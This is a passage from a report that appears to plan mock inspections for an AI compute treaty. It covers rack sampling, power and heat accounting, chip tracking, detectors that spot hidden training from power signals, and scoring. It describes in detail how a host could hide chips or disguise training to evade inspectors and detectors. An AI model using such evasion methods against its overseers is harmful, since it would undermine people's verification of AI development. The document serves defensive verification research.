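| Three refusals by staff who don't know which racks are false | 89% |
| Three informed refusals, each replaced by another random rack | 21% |
| Three informed refusals, each followed by a substitute check that exposes 80% of false racks | 85% |
| Three informed refusals, each giving inspectors another 45 random racks | 88% |
| No refusals, but the host excludes 50 racks of its choice in advance | 0% |

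Three random refusals lower detection by about two percentage points, while three informed ones lower it by more than 70. Refusals will therefore look almost harmless in rounds where the escorts don't know the truth, so organizers should test them in rounds where the chief escort does.

If the host refuses access to a misdeclared rack, letting the inspectors pick another barely helps, because the misdeclared one stays closed. A useful substitute must check the refused rack itself. The host might let inspectors measure its power draw, or show them the machines with the sensitive parts covered. Hosts have a similar duty to offer alternatives under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the exercise, the control team should record what the host offers after each refusal, then test how often that substitute would have exposed a misdeclared rack.

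Another remedy is to discourage refusals by giving the inspectors another random batch of 45 racks after each one. A cheating host would soon run out of refusals. An honest host that refuses also exposes more of its equipment, but it can avoid this by opening the rack.

A harsher rule that treats any refusal as a violation would restore the full 91%, but it would also penalize honest hosts with real secrets. If an honest host has 20 racks that it can't open, about 61% of samples will include at least one of them.

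Exclusions are worse than refusals because the host can use them before the control team draws the sample. A host that may exclude 50 racks can exclude the 50 it has misdeclared, and the inspectors could then open every other rack without finding anything. Settling the exclusions before the draw doesn't solve this, since the concealment team can move the chips into the excluded racks afterwards. Limiting the number of exclusions helps. If the host has 60 misdeclared racks and may exclude only 50, a sample of 45 from the rest has a 39% chance of including at least one of the remaining ten. A treaty can allow exclusions without substitute checks only if everything excluded, at all sites together, is too small to hold a violation that matters.

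The limit has to cover all sites because the host can split a run among them, as Harack and colleagues also assume. But splitting gives inspectors more chances to find a misdeclared rack. If the host hides 50 racks at each of five sites and has three refusals at each, inspectors who visit all five have a 64% chance of finding at least one.

### Rooms missing from the plan

Sampling can't find chips in a room that isn't on the list, so inspectors also need to check the building. Baker and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency does this at civilian nuclear facilities, through a process called design information verification. Its inspectors compare a plant with its declared design and visit during construction to make sure that nobody adds hidden rooms or piping. Inspectors at a data center would look for rooms that could hold an undeclared cluster.

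If each rack needs three square meters, including its share of the aisles, the 50 hidden racks take up 150 square meters. Inspectors who can laser-measure the whole building inside and out should notice that much missing floor space.

A sensible concealment team would therefore leave the room on the plan and call it a storeroom. Inspectors who can look inside will see racks, but if the host declares the room off limits, it becomes another exclusion and needs a substitute check, such as one based on power. Fifty racks of H100s draw about 2.1 megawatts, far more than a storeroom's lights, and almost all of it turns into heat that has to be removed. Inspectors can trace the cables and cooling pipes that enter the room without seeing what is in it.

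Most data centers that a treaty would cover already exist, so inspectors would arrive after builders had closed the walls and floors. Baker and colleagues treat design checks, cameras and searches for undeclared clusters only as supplements. They think these methods either cover too little or could clearly be evaded, even if inspectors apply them well. But evasion can expose the host in other ways. Satellites might miss an underwater data center, for example, but few companies have experience building one, and their employees could reveal the project.

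### A power balance

Inspectors can also compare the electricity entering a building with what the declared equipment should use. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each with the surrounding server equipment. The 32,000 declared accelerators would then draw 41.6 megawatts when busy. Suppose cooling and electrical losses add 20%. The inspectors calculate

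unexplained power = metered supply − declared machines − cooling and losses.

Each term has some error. The standard error is its typical size, and the true value lies within one standard error of the estimate about two-thirds of the time. The figures below are assumptions for illustration.

| Term | Expected power | Assumed standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Metered supply | 49.9 MW | 0.5%, or 0.25 MW |
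| Declared machines | 41.6 MW | 3%, or 1.25 MW |
| Cooling and losses | 8.3 MW | 10%, or 0.83 MW |

If the errors are independent, the standard error of the result is √(0.25² + 1.25² + 0.83²), or about 1.5 megawatts. To keep false alarms to 5%, the inspectors should raise an alarm only when the unexplained power exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 2.5 megawatts.

The 1,600 hidden accelerators and their cooling also draw about 2.5 megawatts, so the inspectors have only an even chance of detecting them. For a 95% chance, the hidden load has to be twice as large, or about 3,200 accelerators. This balance can therefore reliably reveal hidden chips only if they number at least 10% of the declared chips.

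If the percentage errors stay the same, a larger site can hide more chips. A host that declares 100,000 H100s could hide nearly 10,000 more and still have some chance of escaping detection, and 8,000 are enough for a forbidden run lasting a year. FT-34 had the same problem, since an error of about 3% in weight could have hidden nearly all the nuclear material.

More meters help only if inspectors also know how much power the declared machines should use. Metering the computers separately from the cooling leaves the threshold at about 3,200 hidden accelerators, because most of the uncertainty comes from the declared machines. If inspectors also reduce that uncertainty from 3% to 1%, the threshold falls to about 1,200. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters can measure a whole data center, while precise readings for individual chips may require changes to every server. Meters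 on declared racks can't measure the power used in a hidden room, so inspectors still need a meter on the building's supply.

Reaching 1% will be difficult at many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that power accounting works poorly where a hall mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other computers. A host could also run its declared machines below their stated load and use the spare power for hidden ones. To rule this out, inspectors would need to know how busy the declared chips are, which leads to the harder problem of classifying work from power signals.

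The timing of the measurement matters as well, because a host that switches off its hidden chips for a two-day visit loses less than 1% of a year's computation. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring at random times, or so often that cutting back before each measurement would be impractical. They also want inspectors to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and to compare the meter readings with the cooling equipment and the heat the site gives off.

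Measuring heat is useful because a private generator doesn't hide it. If water carries away all 50 megawatts and warms by 10°C, about 1.2 tonnes must flow through the system every second. An error of 0.2°C in that temperature difference changes the result by 2%, or one megawatt, so this check is about as coarse as the electrical one. But to evade both checks, a host would need a separate power supply and a separate way to get rid of heat. Wasil and colleagues list both kinds of evasion, including siting a data center at a power plant and sending its heat into a large body of water.

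Governments may be willing to share electricity records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with proposals for enforcement, describes such data as generally less sensitive than other intelligence. Inspectors could collect the records before arriving and use them to decide where to spend their two days.

### Following chips from the factory

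Another check tracks the supply of chips, since a host can only hide chips it has obtained. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips. They propose a registry that records where every such chip goes after it leaves the factory and is updated at each sale. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors confirm the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction, perhaps with an exemption for people who own only a few. They include this check, unlike design checks, in their main layers of verification because it could work even if a host spread its chips over many small sites.

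Inspectors could likely detect a small diversion by tracing relatively few chips. Nvidia was expected to ship up to two million H100s in 2024, according to Baker and colleagues. If a state had diverted 8,000 of two million chips, or 0.4%, inspectors who traced 750 random chips would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that wasn't in its recorded location.

Honest errors in the records make this less impressive. If the records are wrong for 1% of honestly owned chips, the 750 checks will turn up seven or eight innocent discrepancies along with about three real violations. The inspectors then have to investigate each case, and a host can blame missing chips on scrapped equipment or a clerk's error. A rule requiring owners to return the remains of broken chips would remove the first excuse.

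Chips sold before the registry existed are a bigger problem. The draft treaty would have national authorities collect several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors and compare them with declared clusters. International inspectors would see only limited samples of those records. This protects commercial secrets, but it means the authorities of the suspected state do most of the checking. If that state is cheating, the inspectors need records that it doesn't control.

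Customs records from other countries could help detect hidden chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports that far exceed what a region's declared facilities need. They point to Blue Lantern, an American program that checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. But a state could make its own chips, collect older ones or buy through shell companies.

In a mock inspection, the control team can write purchase and delivery records that fit the concealment team's cover story imperfectly, as real records probably would. In some rounds, the concealment team is allowed to alter only the host's copies, as if the manufacturer were foreign, and in others it can alter the manufacturer's copies too. If detection falls sharply when the team can alter both sets, the check depends on records held abroad, and a treaty would have to secure access to them.

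### True counts, false performance

If a facility has the declared number of chips but they are faster than declared, counting them won't reveal it, and the power balance may not either. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computation per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. A chip two years newer than the declared model could therefore do about 2.6 times as much computation on the same power.

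Inspectors could ask the host to run a standard test on a selected machine, but the result would show only that the chip is at least that fast, since the host can slow it down. A better method is to compare the chip itself with a known example. Baker and colleagues suggest this comparison or, for more precision, removing the chip's layers one by one and scanning the circuits. Removing the layers destroys the chip, so inspectors could examine only a small sample this way. Baker and colleagues don't want inspectors to rely on the manufacturer's figures, because the manufacturer might be colluding with the host.

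Undeclared links are harder to find by sampling. A few cables can connect many racks, so the undeclared share is tiny. If a hall has 10,000 cables and ten of them are undeclared, a random check of 45 has only a 4% chance of finding one. Inspectors would do better to check every connection that crosses the boundary of a permitted group, but they would then need to examine the cabling, which the host may want to keep secret.

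Seals and cameras can reduce the need for repeat inspections. The cameras that Scher and Thiergart propose could show whether anybody adds chips, swaps them or changes the limits on connections, and both sides would monitor everything that goes in or out. Wasil and colleagues cite the nuclear agency's seals, which have unique identifiers and show signs of any opening. But these devices only show whether a site has changed since inspectors installed them, so they would not reveal a violation that the first inventory missed.

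Tamper checks also depend on preparation. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could easily tell whether someone had modified a chip if it had good tamper evidence from the start. They expect such protection to take one to five years to develop, though inspectors could add some versions to existing chips. Tamper evidence wouldn't prevent tampering, so someone has to check the seals and act on what they find. Baker and colleagues suggest examining a random sample of the sealed enclosures, which makes refusing access to an enclosure as damaging as refusing access to a rack.

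### Letting the concealment team choose

As Baker and colleagues note, a host that wants to avoid detection will exploit the weakest check, so the overall chance of catching it is roughly the chance that this check succeeds. In the example, inspectors who may open every selected rack have a 91% chance of selecting a misdeclared one. They have about an even chance of noticing the hidden room from its power use alone, and a 4% chance of selecting an undeclared cable. Improving the sample of racks would do little to stop a host that can use undeclared cables.

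The organizers should assign the type of violation in some rounds, so they can measure each check separately, and let the concealment team choose it in others. If the team keeps choosing the same hiding place, the inspection rules probably need work there. The team should also be free to divide the chips between hiding places, because two violations that are each too small to notice can add up to one that matters. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the threshold for each check at half the size of the violation that the treaty as a whole must catch. For a run that needs 8,000 chips, each check would then have to find 4,000.

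## Hiding a large training run on declared chips

A host with a truthful inventory can still break the treaty by training a forbidden model on chips it has declared. At the site with 100,000 H100s, the training run would need about 32% of the chips for 90 days or 8% for a year. Opening racks would not reveal the run, and a power balance would look normal if the run replaced declared work. Inspectors need to know what kind of work the chips are doing, preferably without reading the host's data.

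In four studies from 2026, researchers measured or simulated the physical traces of AI training, then disguised the training to see whether a detector would still find it. In a fifth study, researchers calculated how much computation an operator could hide from a power meter. The studies had no human inspectors, but they give measured results on what the instruments at access level 4 can do when the host tries to cheat.

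### Why training has a rhythm

During inference, a finished model answers a request by running the data through a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's numbers should change, and an update that changes them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

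These steps also draw power differently. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update is the clearest sign of training. Memory speed probably limits the update, so the chip does less arithmetic and its power draw dips briefly.

During training on a large cluster, the whole building's power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. The chips compute at high power, then exchange corrections at lower power, and they stay in sync because every step waits for the slowest chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model adapted from earlier research, in which this cycle takes about a second and power falls by roughly 30% during the exchange. Serving customers also has phases, because reading a prompt takes more power than generating the reply. But requests arrive at random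 and the server regroups them at every step, so the power varies without a regular cycle.

How hard a chip is working is a weaker clue. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100. Of these, 101 fell within the range for training on a standard measure, the amount of arithmetic a chip does for each byte it moves. Detectors therefore rely mainly on how a signal changes over time.

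A steady rhythm doesn't prove that anyone is training a model, either. Kimpson and colleagues list workloads other than training that could have one, such as bulk evaluation jobs or servers that only process prompts. They also found a slow pulse on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, caused by the chip's own power management.

### Where the sensor sits and who controls it

Rahman and Tajdari read nine signals once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, from counters that Nvidia already builds into its chips. This barely slows the chip and costs almost nothing, but the readings pass through software controlled by the operator, who could forge them. The results hold only if future hardware prevents such forgery.

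Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a coil around the power cables of one H200, the H100's successor, and sampled the current ten million times a second. The inspectors would own the coil, so the operator could change the reading only by changing what the chip was running. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same kind of coil on an H200 that the same company hosted.

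Few operators would let inspectors put a coil on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues think a treaty is more likely to provide for meters on racks or on the building's supply, so they studied a building meter. Because they had no measurements from a real facility, they simulated the readings. In the simulation, a modest meter is enough if it takes two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, detection falls to 32%, because the longer average smooths away the rhythm the detector needs.

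The experiments are tiny compared with the clusters that a treaty would cover. Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, but never used more than eight chips at once. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, and 421 of those were disguised. Gargiulo and Kulp used 17 open AI models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They made 930 honest recordings and 680 disguised ones, each five seconds long, for a total of about two and a quarter hours. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours in 62 runs, and all the AI work used a single model with 168 million parameters. The building study used simulations, with 200 five-minute readings for each setting and 200 day-long runs for each of the two strongest disguises.

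The simulated or acted operators also differed in how much they knew about the detection system. Rahman and Tajdari played both sides through five rounds, inventing disguises and then retraining the detector. In the last round, the evader could examine the inner workings of the previous round's detector. The operator in the building study knew the detector, its alarm threshold and the meter's specification. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises and Kimpson tried five, and none changed in response to the detector.

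### From a trace to an alarm

Rahman and Tajdari used a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, and so did Gargiulo and Kulp. Each pair gave their program labeled recordings of training, inference and other computing, from which it learned which features went with each label. Each detector first determines whether the chip is doing AI work and, if so, whether that work is training. For the second step, neither detector uses the absolute level of the signal, which an operator could easily adjust.

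The building meter requires a different method, because the rhythm of a large run drifts as components heat up or slow down. In the simulation, a test that looked for a strong signal at one frequency found 98% of runs with a constant rhythm. When the rhythm wandered by 0.4 cycles a second, it found only 23%. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a moving line. It cuts a five-minute reading into 36 overlapping frames and picks one of 23 frequency steps in each, so as to maximize

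*V* = (1/36) × [Σ *L*ⱼ(*k*ⱼ) − Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁|].

Here *k*ⱼ is the frequency step picked in frame *j*, and *L*ⱼ measures how far that frequency stands above the typical level in the frame. The second sum penalizes jumps between frequencies. Training scores high because it produces one strong line that moves slowly through the frames, while inference produces only scattered peaks, which incur large penalties when connected. With the alarm threshold set so that 1% of honest readings exceed it, this tracker found every run at the drift where the simpler test had failed.

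Inspectors can accumulate evidence by watching for longer than five minutes. For each reading, Kimpson and colleagues estimate the probability *p* that honest work would score at least as high, and calculate 1/(2√*p*). They multiply the results and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A reading with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, while one with *p* = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. If the readings are independent, an honest site has at most a 0.1% chance of setting off the alarm, however long the inspectors watch.

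### How much the detectors caught

The table gives results for single readings. A new disguise is one that the detector had no examples of.

| Study | Length of a reading | Undisguised training detected | Training under new disguises detected | Honest work flagged | Cost of disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 30 seconds | 99%, mixed with known disguises | 43–100%, average 92% | 3.1% | Not measured |
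| Gargiulo and Kulp | 5 seconds | 94–100% | Three disguises: 99–100%; one: 48–88% | No comparable figure | Training 28–69% slower |
| Kimpson and colleagues, building meter | 5 minutes | 96–100% | 27–100% | 1%, set in advance | Up to 375% more time, or 93–267% more computation |
| Kimpson | 5 seconds | 100% | At least 99.9% | 0.6% of text generation, 0.1% of idle time | Not measured |

The results in the table can't be ranked against each other. The building meter's results come from a simulation and the others from real chips. Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2% accuracy covers 1,396 runs, nearly the whole collection, so it must include disguised training as well as honest work. Gargiulo and Kulp's 97% figure is the accuracy of sorting undisguised recordings into training, inference and other work, not a false-alarm rate. Kimpson's detector looks for undeclared work of any kind, which is easier to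 detect than training specifically. He measured its detection rates on recordings from the development phase, but its false-alarm rates on a separate test day. The table omits the fifth study because it measures hidden computation, not detection.

Monitoring that misses training in most single readings can still detect most runs within a day. The most effective disguise in the building study hid training in 73% of five-minute readings, but evidence accumulated across readings exposed 44% of the disguised runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Under the second most effective disguise, every run was exposed within six hours. However, 25 of the 200 runs under the most effective disguise would probably never have set off the alarm, because the evidence against them did not grow over time.

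Even a low false-alarm rate becomes a problem on a large site. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. If each of the 4,096 accelerators in the imagined hall had its own monitor with that rate, inspectors would get about 465 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine evidence from many chips before acting, and none of the hardware experiments tested how to do that.

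### Known disguises and new ones

Rahman and Tajdari's detector always caught disguises it had been trained on. When they left one family of disguises out of training, detection stayed above 90% for 15 of the 20 families but fell to 43% for the worst. Gargiulo and Kulp also found that an unfamiliar disguise was more of a problem than an unfamiliar AI model. For their hardest disguise, the detector caught 86–100% of cases when only the model was new to it, but 48–88% when the disguise was new.

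They raised the second range to 98–100% by adding a rule that looks for the power dip during the update. They designed the rule after studying this disguise, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work against a trick nobody had thought of.

In each of Rahman and Tajdari's rounds, the defender moved last and could learn from the evader's newest disguises. A treaty inspector would usually have to rely on a detector built before the host devised its disguise. The detection rates for each round's new disguises before the defender retrained the detector come closest to that situation, so they are more relevant to a mock inspection than the headline figure of 98.2%. They ranged from 20% to 95% in the second round and from 48% to 57% in the third. In the fifth, when the evader had studied the detector, the lowest rate was 6%.

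On the other hand, the hardest disguise to detect in both studies involved a lightweight form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of an existing model. Such fine-tuning would matter under a treaty that restricted modifications to powerful models, but it is a poor substitute for training a new model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of their disguised runs that used several chips at once. These runs are closer to a large training run, though they were still on a single server.

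Training a detector on more disguises can also cause more false alarms. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector from their published recordings and applied them to his own. The version trained without disguises missed one hidden run completely and flagged 2.4% of ordinary prompt reading as training. The version trained with disguises caught all three hidden runs in the comparison, but it also flagged all of the ordinary prompt reading. Inspectors who relied on it would have accused an honest host of training whenever the host's chips were reading prompts. The comparison isn't fair to the original detector, though, because Kimpson's copies were less accurate than the originals on the original data.

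### Checking that a chip does only declared work

Inspectors can check whether a signal looks like the work the host declared, rather than whether it looks like training. Kimpson recorded a chip while it processed prompts, generated text and sat idle, then fitted a detector to those recordings alone. The detector needs no examples of cheating, so a new disguise has no special advantage unless it resembles the declared work.

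He ran this check as a continuous monitor that raises an alarm when three of five consecutive readings look wrong. During the test day, the chip switched between inference and hidden training in episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that he scored, usually within about three seconds, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, most of which were idle time. It raised none during declared inference, but that lasted less than half an hour, too short to rule out a true rate of up to six false alarms an hour.

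The weak point is the reference recordings of declared work. Inspectors can rely on them only if the host did no training during the recording, which is why Kimpson compares them to the template in warhead inspections.

He distinguishes between loud and silent failures. If the reference recordings leave out something the host is allowed to do, the monitor fails loudly. With recordings of only text generation, the alarm stayed on for 99.97% of idle time, which inspectors would soon notice. If training gets into the recordings, the monitor can fail silently. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one hidden run completely and flagged honest work less often than before.

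Inspectors can test for silent failure by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it, but an easy test can miss the problem. The damaged monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while it missed the hidden run. Kimpson therefore recommends test cases that look as much like declared work as the hidden work would. He also recommends witnessing the reference recordings, and spreading them over several days because, in a rough check, a monitor using a reference from one session flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

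A host that serves many models under changing loads would have to declare and record far more than three kinds of work, and Kimpson did not test how the effort would grow. His monitor was also in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared but harmless non-AI work, while a classifier that detects training raised no alarm. But the classifier will flag small training runs even at a site where the treaty allows them. Neither alarm proves a violation, so someone has to ask the host what happened and decide whether to believe the answer.

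### The price of a disguise

The studies report the slowdown from disguising training in different ways. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Kimpson and colleagues measured some of their disguises on a real A100. One, which delayed the training, made it take 159% longer but hid only 24% of five-minute readings from the simulated meter.

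The two most effective disguises in the building study did not slow the computation, but the model learned less from the same amount of it. The disguise that hid 73% of readings needed 93% more computation than open training to reach the same quality, and the one that hid 55% needed 267% more. Better tuning reduced the 93% to 81%. Kimpson and colleagues measured this on a language model with 30 million parameters, and the increase could be larger or smaller for a frontier model.

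If the 93% penalty did apply, a forbidden run that would take 32,000 H100s 90 days without concealment would take about 174 days with it. The host would need about 62,000 chips to finish the concealed run in 90 days. The extra time or chips would also give inspectors more chances to catch it by other means. A company paying for its own chips might find this too expensive, but a government that badly wanted the model might not.

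Some disguises may be detectable with other instruments. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a metering plug and compared its total power with the graphics chip's own reading. With some disguises, the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 during ordinary work. A cheap wall meter could detect this difference, which the chip's counters couldn't register.

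A host might also install equipment that smooths the building's power draw. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate an energy store large enough to erase the rhythm. Such a store would cost money but would not slow training. Honest operators also have reason to buy smoothing equipment, because large swings in power draw can disturb the electricity grid. Inspectors could respond by placing a meter between the equipment and the chips, if the host gives them access.

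### How much computation can stay hidden

The fifth study, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), ignored the rhythm and considered only total energy. The inspectors know what work the host declared and trust the meter. They raise an alarm if the chip uses more energy than the declared work could require. But the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed, so inspectors have to allow for a range. A host whose declared work uses less energy than the top of that range can use the difference for other work.

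As a share of everything the chip could do at full speed in its declared format, the hidden computation can't exceed the smaller of

[*h* × (*r*high − *r*low) + *b*] / *r*hidden and (1 − *h*) × *g*.

The declared work takes up a share *h* of the chip's capacity and uses between *r*low and *r*high of energy per operation. Each hidden operation uses at least *r*hidden. The term *b* covers uncertainty about cooling, idle power and other overheads, and *g* is how many times faster the chip runs in the hidden work's number format. The first expression is the limit set by energy, and the second is the limit set by free time on the chip.

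Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation on A100s in the laboratory, using the chip's own energy counter. Declared operations used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and hidden ones at least 0.51, with an overhead uncertainty of about 0.13 picojoules per operation at full speed. The host can hide the most work when declared work uses 42% of the chip. With *g* = 2, both expressions then give 1.16, so a power meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared-format capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format.

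That figure is a worst case that no real schedule may reach. In an actual test, an honest run and a cheating run were matched in energy use, and the cheating run did hidden work worth 41% of capacity. The true limit for this setup lies between the two figures. The 41% counts raw operations rather than useful training, so it doesn't mean that a host could train a model unnoticed on 41% of its chips.

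If inspectors can rerun the declared work and also know the chip's clock speed, the worst-case limit falls from 1.16 to 0.34. Rerunning barely helps without the clock speed, and no method for checking the clock speed is ready for use. If inspectors can also assume that the hidden work uses as much energy as a realistic piece of an AI model, the limit falls to 0.071. Tighter assumptions about overhead lower it to 0.059.

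Even 5.9% could be too much at a large site. The same share of 100,000 H100s would provide 10²⁶ operations in about 196 days. Kimpson and colleagues don't extend their result to other chips or whole facilities, so this is only a rough indication of how little hidden computing a treaty could allow.

Rahman and Tajdari are more optimistic. They argue that the extra energy needed for the backward pass is a physical constraint that an evader can't escape, and that defenders have the advantage. This is true if inspectors know how much text the host processed and how efficiently, because they can then compare the host's energy use with that of inference on the same amount of text at the same efficiency. The energy study makes the stronger case about total energy, because it assumes that inspectors don't know the efficiency, which seems closer to a real inspection.

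The building study, by the same three researchers, is optimistic about power meters. The two results are compatible because a hidden run can stay within the energy allowance and still have a rhythm in its power use that gives it away. But the building detector works only on training with regular steps, and the researchers tested it only on runs that made up at least 20% of the load. That range includes a 90-day run on 32% of the chips but not a year-long run on 8%, which nobody has shown the meter would detect.

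Sensors on individual chips would suit the year-long run better, because a chip that trains full time stands out no matter how many others are serving customers. As with sampled records, 36 randomly placed coils would give a 95% chance of landing on at least one of the 8% of chips used for training. This holds only if the host can't move the training to chips without coils. An operator that can see the coils and controls the scheduling could move it in minutes, so inspectors would have to cover every chip or keep the host from knowing which sensors were live.

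### What is missing from these tests

None of the hardware experiments used more than one server, so they didn't include the traffic between servers, the failures or the mix of jobs found in a large cluster. The five studies are also not fully independent. Kimpson worked on three of them, and both coil experiments used equipment from the same company, so a mistake in a shared method or setup could affect several results.

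In the two coil experiments, the operator followed a script and could not react to an alarm. In Rahman and Tajdari's study, the evader could react, but the same team designed both the evasion and the detector. A separate concealment team might find disguises that the detector's designers would overlook, or might fail to make a published disguise work on an unfamiliar cluster.

The experimenters always put the sensors where they wanted, with no escort restricting access to a cable and no security officer objecting to ten million readings a second. Such an objection would be reasonable, because similar physical signals revealed the design and weights of AI models, and even users' text, in earlier research that Gargiulo and Kulp cite. The counters that Rahman and Tajdari used don't contain weights or training data, but neither study measured how much a skilled rival could learn from the recordings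 behind its detection rate.

The experiments also end when the alarm goes off, so they don't test how inspectors would handle the host's explanation. In an inspection, the host's engineer might blame a software update, a power controller or an overdue batch job, and the explanation might be true. Accepting every plausible explanation could make a detector with a 99% success rate useless, but the false alarms could become intolerable if the inspector accepted none.

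### A round with inspectors in it

A mock inspection could begin with 64 accelerators in eight connected servers. This is far smaller than a frontier cluster, but large enough to spread training across servers. The host declares two models that answer requests from simulated customers, and one small training job that the treaty allows. The inspectors get a meter on the electricity supply to all eight servers and coils on eight of the chips. They may move the coils twice without notice.

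The inspectors first record the declared work on three separate days. The host's security staff decide in advance what the inspectors may watch during the recordings and which details of the signal they may keep. The concealment team may interfere with the recordings within the rules of the exercise.

The control team then draws lots to decide whether the round is cheating or honest. In a cheating round, the concealment team runs forbidden training for five days, using between 8% and 32% of the computing time, as in the year-long and 90-day runs. It gets a copy of the detector several weeks beforehand, after which the inspectors may not retrain it. In an honest round, the host runs bulk evaluation jobs, restarts a failed server and installs an update, so that alarms can have innocent causes.

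When an alarm goes off, the inspectors question the host's engineers, who answer truthfully in honest rounds and may lie in cheating ones. The control team should have some engineers relay explanations they believe to be true, so that the engineers' manner doesn't reveal which kind of round it is. The inspectors may ask for logs, move a coil or have a sample of the work rerun. The host may refuse a fixed number of requests if it offers another check instead. At the end, the inspectors write down whether they found a violation, found none or could not tell.

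The control team also records the result the detector would have given on its own. If that result was right and the inspectors were wrong, the organizers can look up which explanation persuaded the inspectors. The disclosure specialists use the same recordings as the inspectors to try to infer model sizes, job timings and anything else the host wanted to protect.

To measure how the disguise affects training time and model quality, the concealment team repeats its training openly on the same chips. The team may then study how the inspectors caught it and prepare a better attempt, while the detector stays the same. In a second series, the inspectors may update the detector before the new attempt. Each five-day round takes about 7,700 chip-hours, not counting the open run.

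## Scoring the exercise and judging what it shows

When a round ends, the inspectors hand in a written verdict and the control team opens its sealed record. Comparing the two shows whether the inspectors were right. The control team has to record more than the verdict to learn why they were right or wrong and how much the inspection burdened each side.

### The scoring sheet

The sheet below covers one imagined round, in which the concealment team hid 512 chips in a customer's cage.

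| Entry | What the controllers write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Violation, no violation or cannot tell | Violation |
| Probability | The inspectors' own estimate that the host cheated | 70% |
| Reason | The place and method the inspectors named, checked against the sealed record | "Extra chips in the storeroom": wrong, so no credit |
| Disclosure | Each distinct protected detail that came into view, graded by the host's security staff | Nine details, two of them serious |
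| Cost of concealment | Staff hours, purchases, lost computing time, and how many people had to know | 60 hours, €4,000, no lost time, 11 people |
| Conditions | Access level, preparation time, refusals, time of discovery | Level 2, two weeks, one refusal, not discovered |

The storeroom in this round was empty, so a host accused of hiding chips there could have opened the door and embarrassed the inspectors. A scorer who looked only at the verdict would still count the round as a detection. Inspectors who accuse the host at random in 30% of rounds will be right in about 30% of the cheating rounds without finding anything.

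In the laboratory part of FT-34, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency credited a team with a detection only if it picked out an altered sample and named the method of cheating. For the weapons, the agency required only a plausible reason. The laboratory rule suits an AI exercise better, and the sealed record makes it easy to apply.

The organizers should still report the detection rate both with and without this credit. The credited rate measures what the access let inspectors find. The plain rate should be used to interpret an accusation, because a government that receives one has no sealed record to check it against. Any accusation in an honest round counts as a false alarm, whatever the reason for it.

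The results need a separate column for "cannot tell" verdicts. If 30% of cheating rounds end in that verdict but only 10% of honest rounds do, it is mild evidence of cheating, and counting the verdict as a clean report would discard that evidence.

The probability entry helps distinguish confident inspectors from lucky ones. One simple score is the squared error. Inspectors who put the chance of cheating at 70% score 0.3², or 0.09, if the host cheated and 0.7², or 0.49, if the host was honest. Lower scores are better, and a team that always says 50% gets 0.25. The laboratory specialists who reviewed the 1967 data also attached a percentage to every call. With percentages, the organizers can work out how a stricter or looser standard of proof would have changed the number of detected violations and false alarms, without rerunning the rounds.

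### Finding an access level that is worse on both counts

The organizers can compare access levels by plotting each one on a graph, with disclosure on the horizontal axis and detection on the vertical axis. If one level is above and to the left of another, it offers more detection for less disclosure, so the organizers can drop the other without deciding how much a secret is worth. Choosing among the remaining levels requires that decision, which governments should make.

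The detection rate alone can mislead, because inspectors who become more suspicious catch more cheats but also accuse more honest hosts. Plotting the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate is safer. Inspectors who accuse at random score zero on average, however often they accuse.

In FT-34, level A4 appears to have been worse than A3 for four-man teams, both for catching fakes and for protecting classified information. When these teams moved from A3 to A4 and received X-ray plates, the share of fakes they caught fell from 75% to 62%. They also began calling some real weapons fake, which they had not done at A3. The number of classified items exposed across the exercise rose from 60 to 112. On these figures, a government using four-man teams should not have offered the X-rays.

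The two-man teams got the opposite result. Their overall accuracy stayed at 61% from A2 to A3, then rose to 83% with the X-rays. The drop among the four-man teams amounts to four more mistakes in 36 calls. A gap at least that large would turn up about one time in three even if the X-rays made no difference. Before dropping a level, the organizers need to check that the difference is too large to attribute to chance, and preferably that somebody can explain it.

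### What ten rounds can prove

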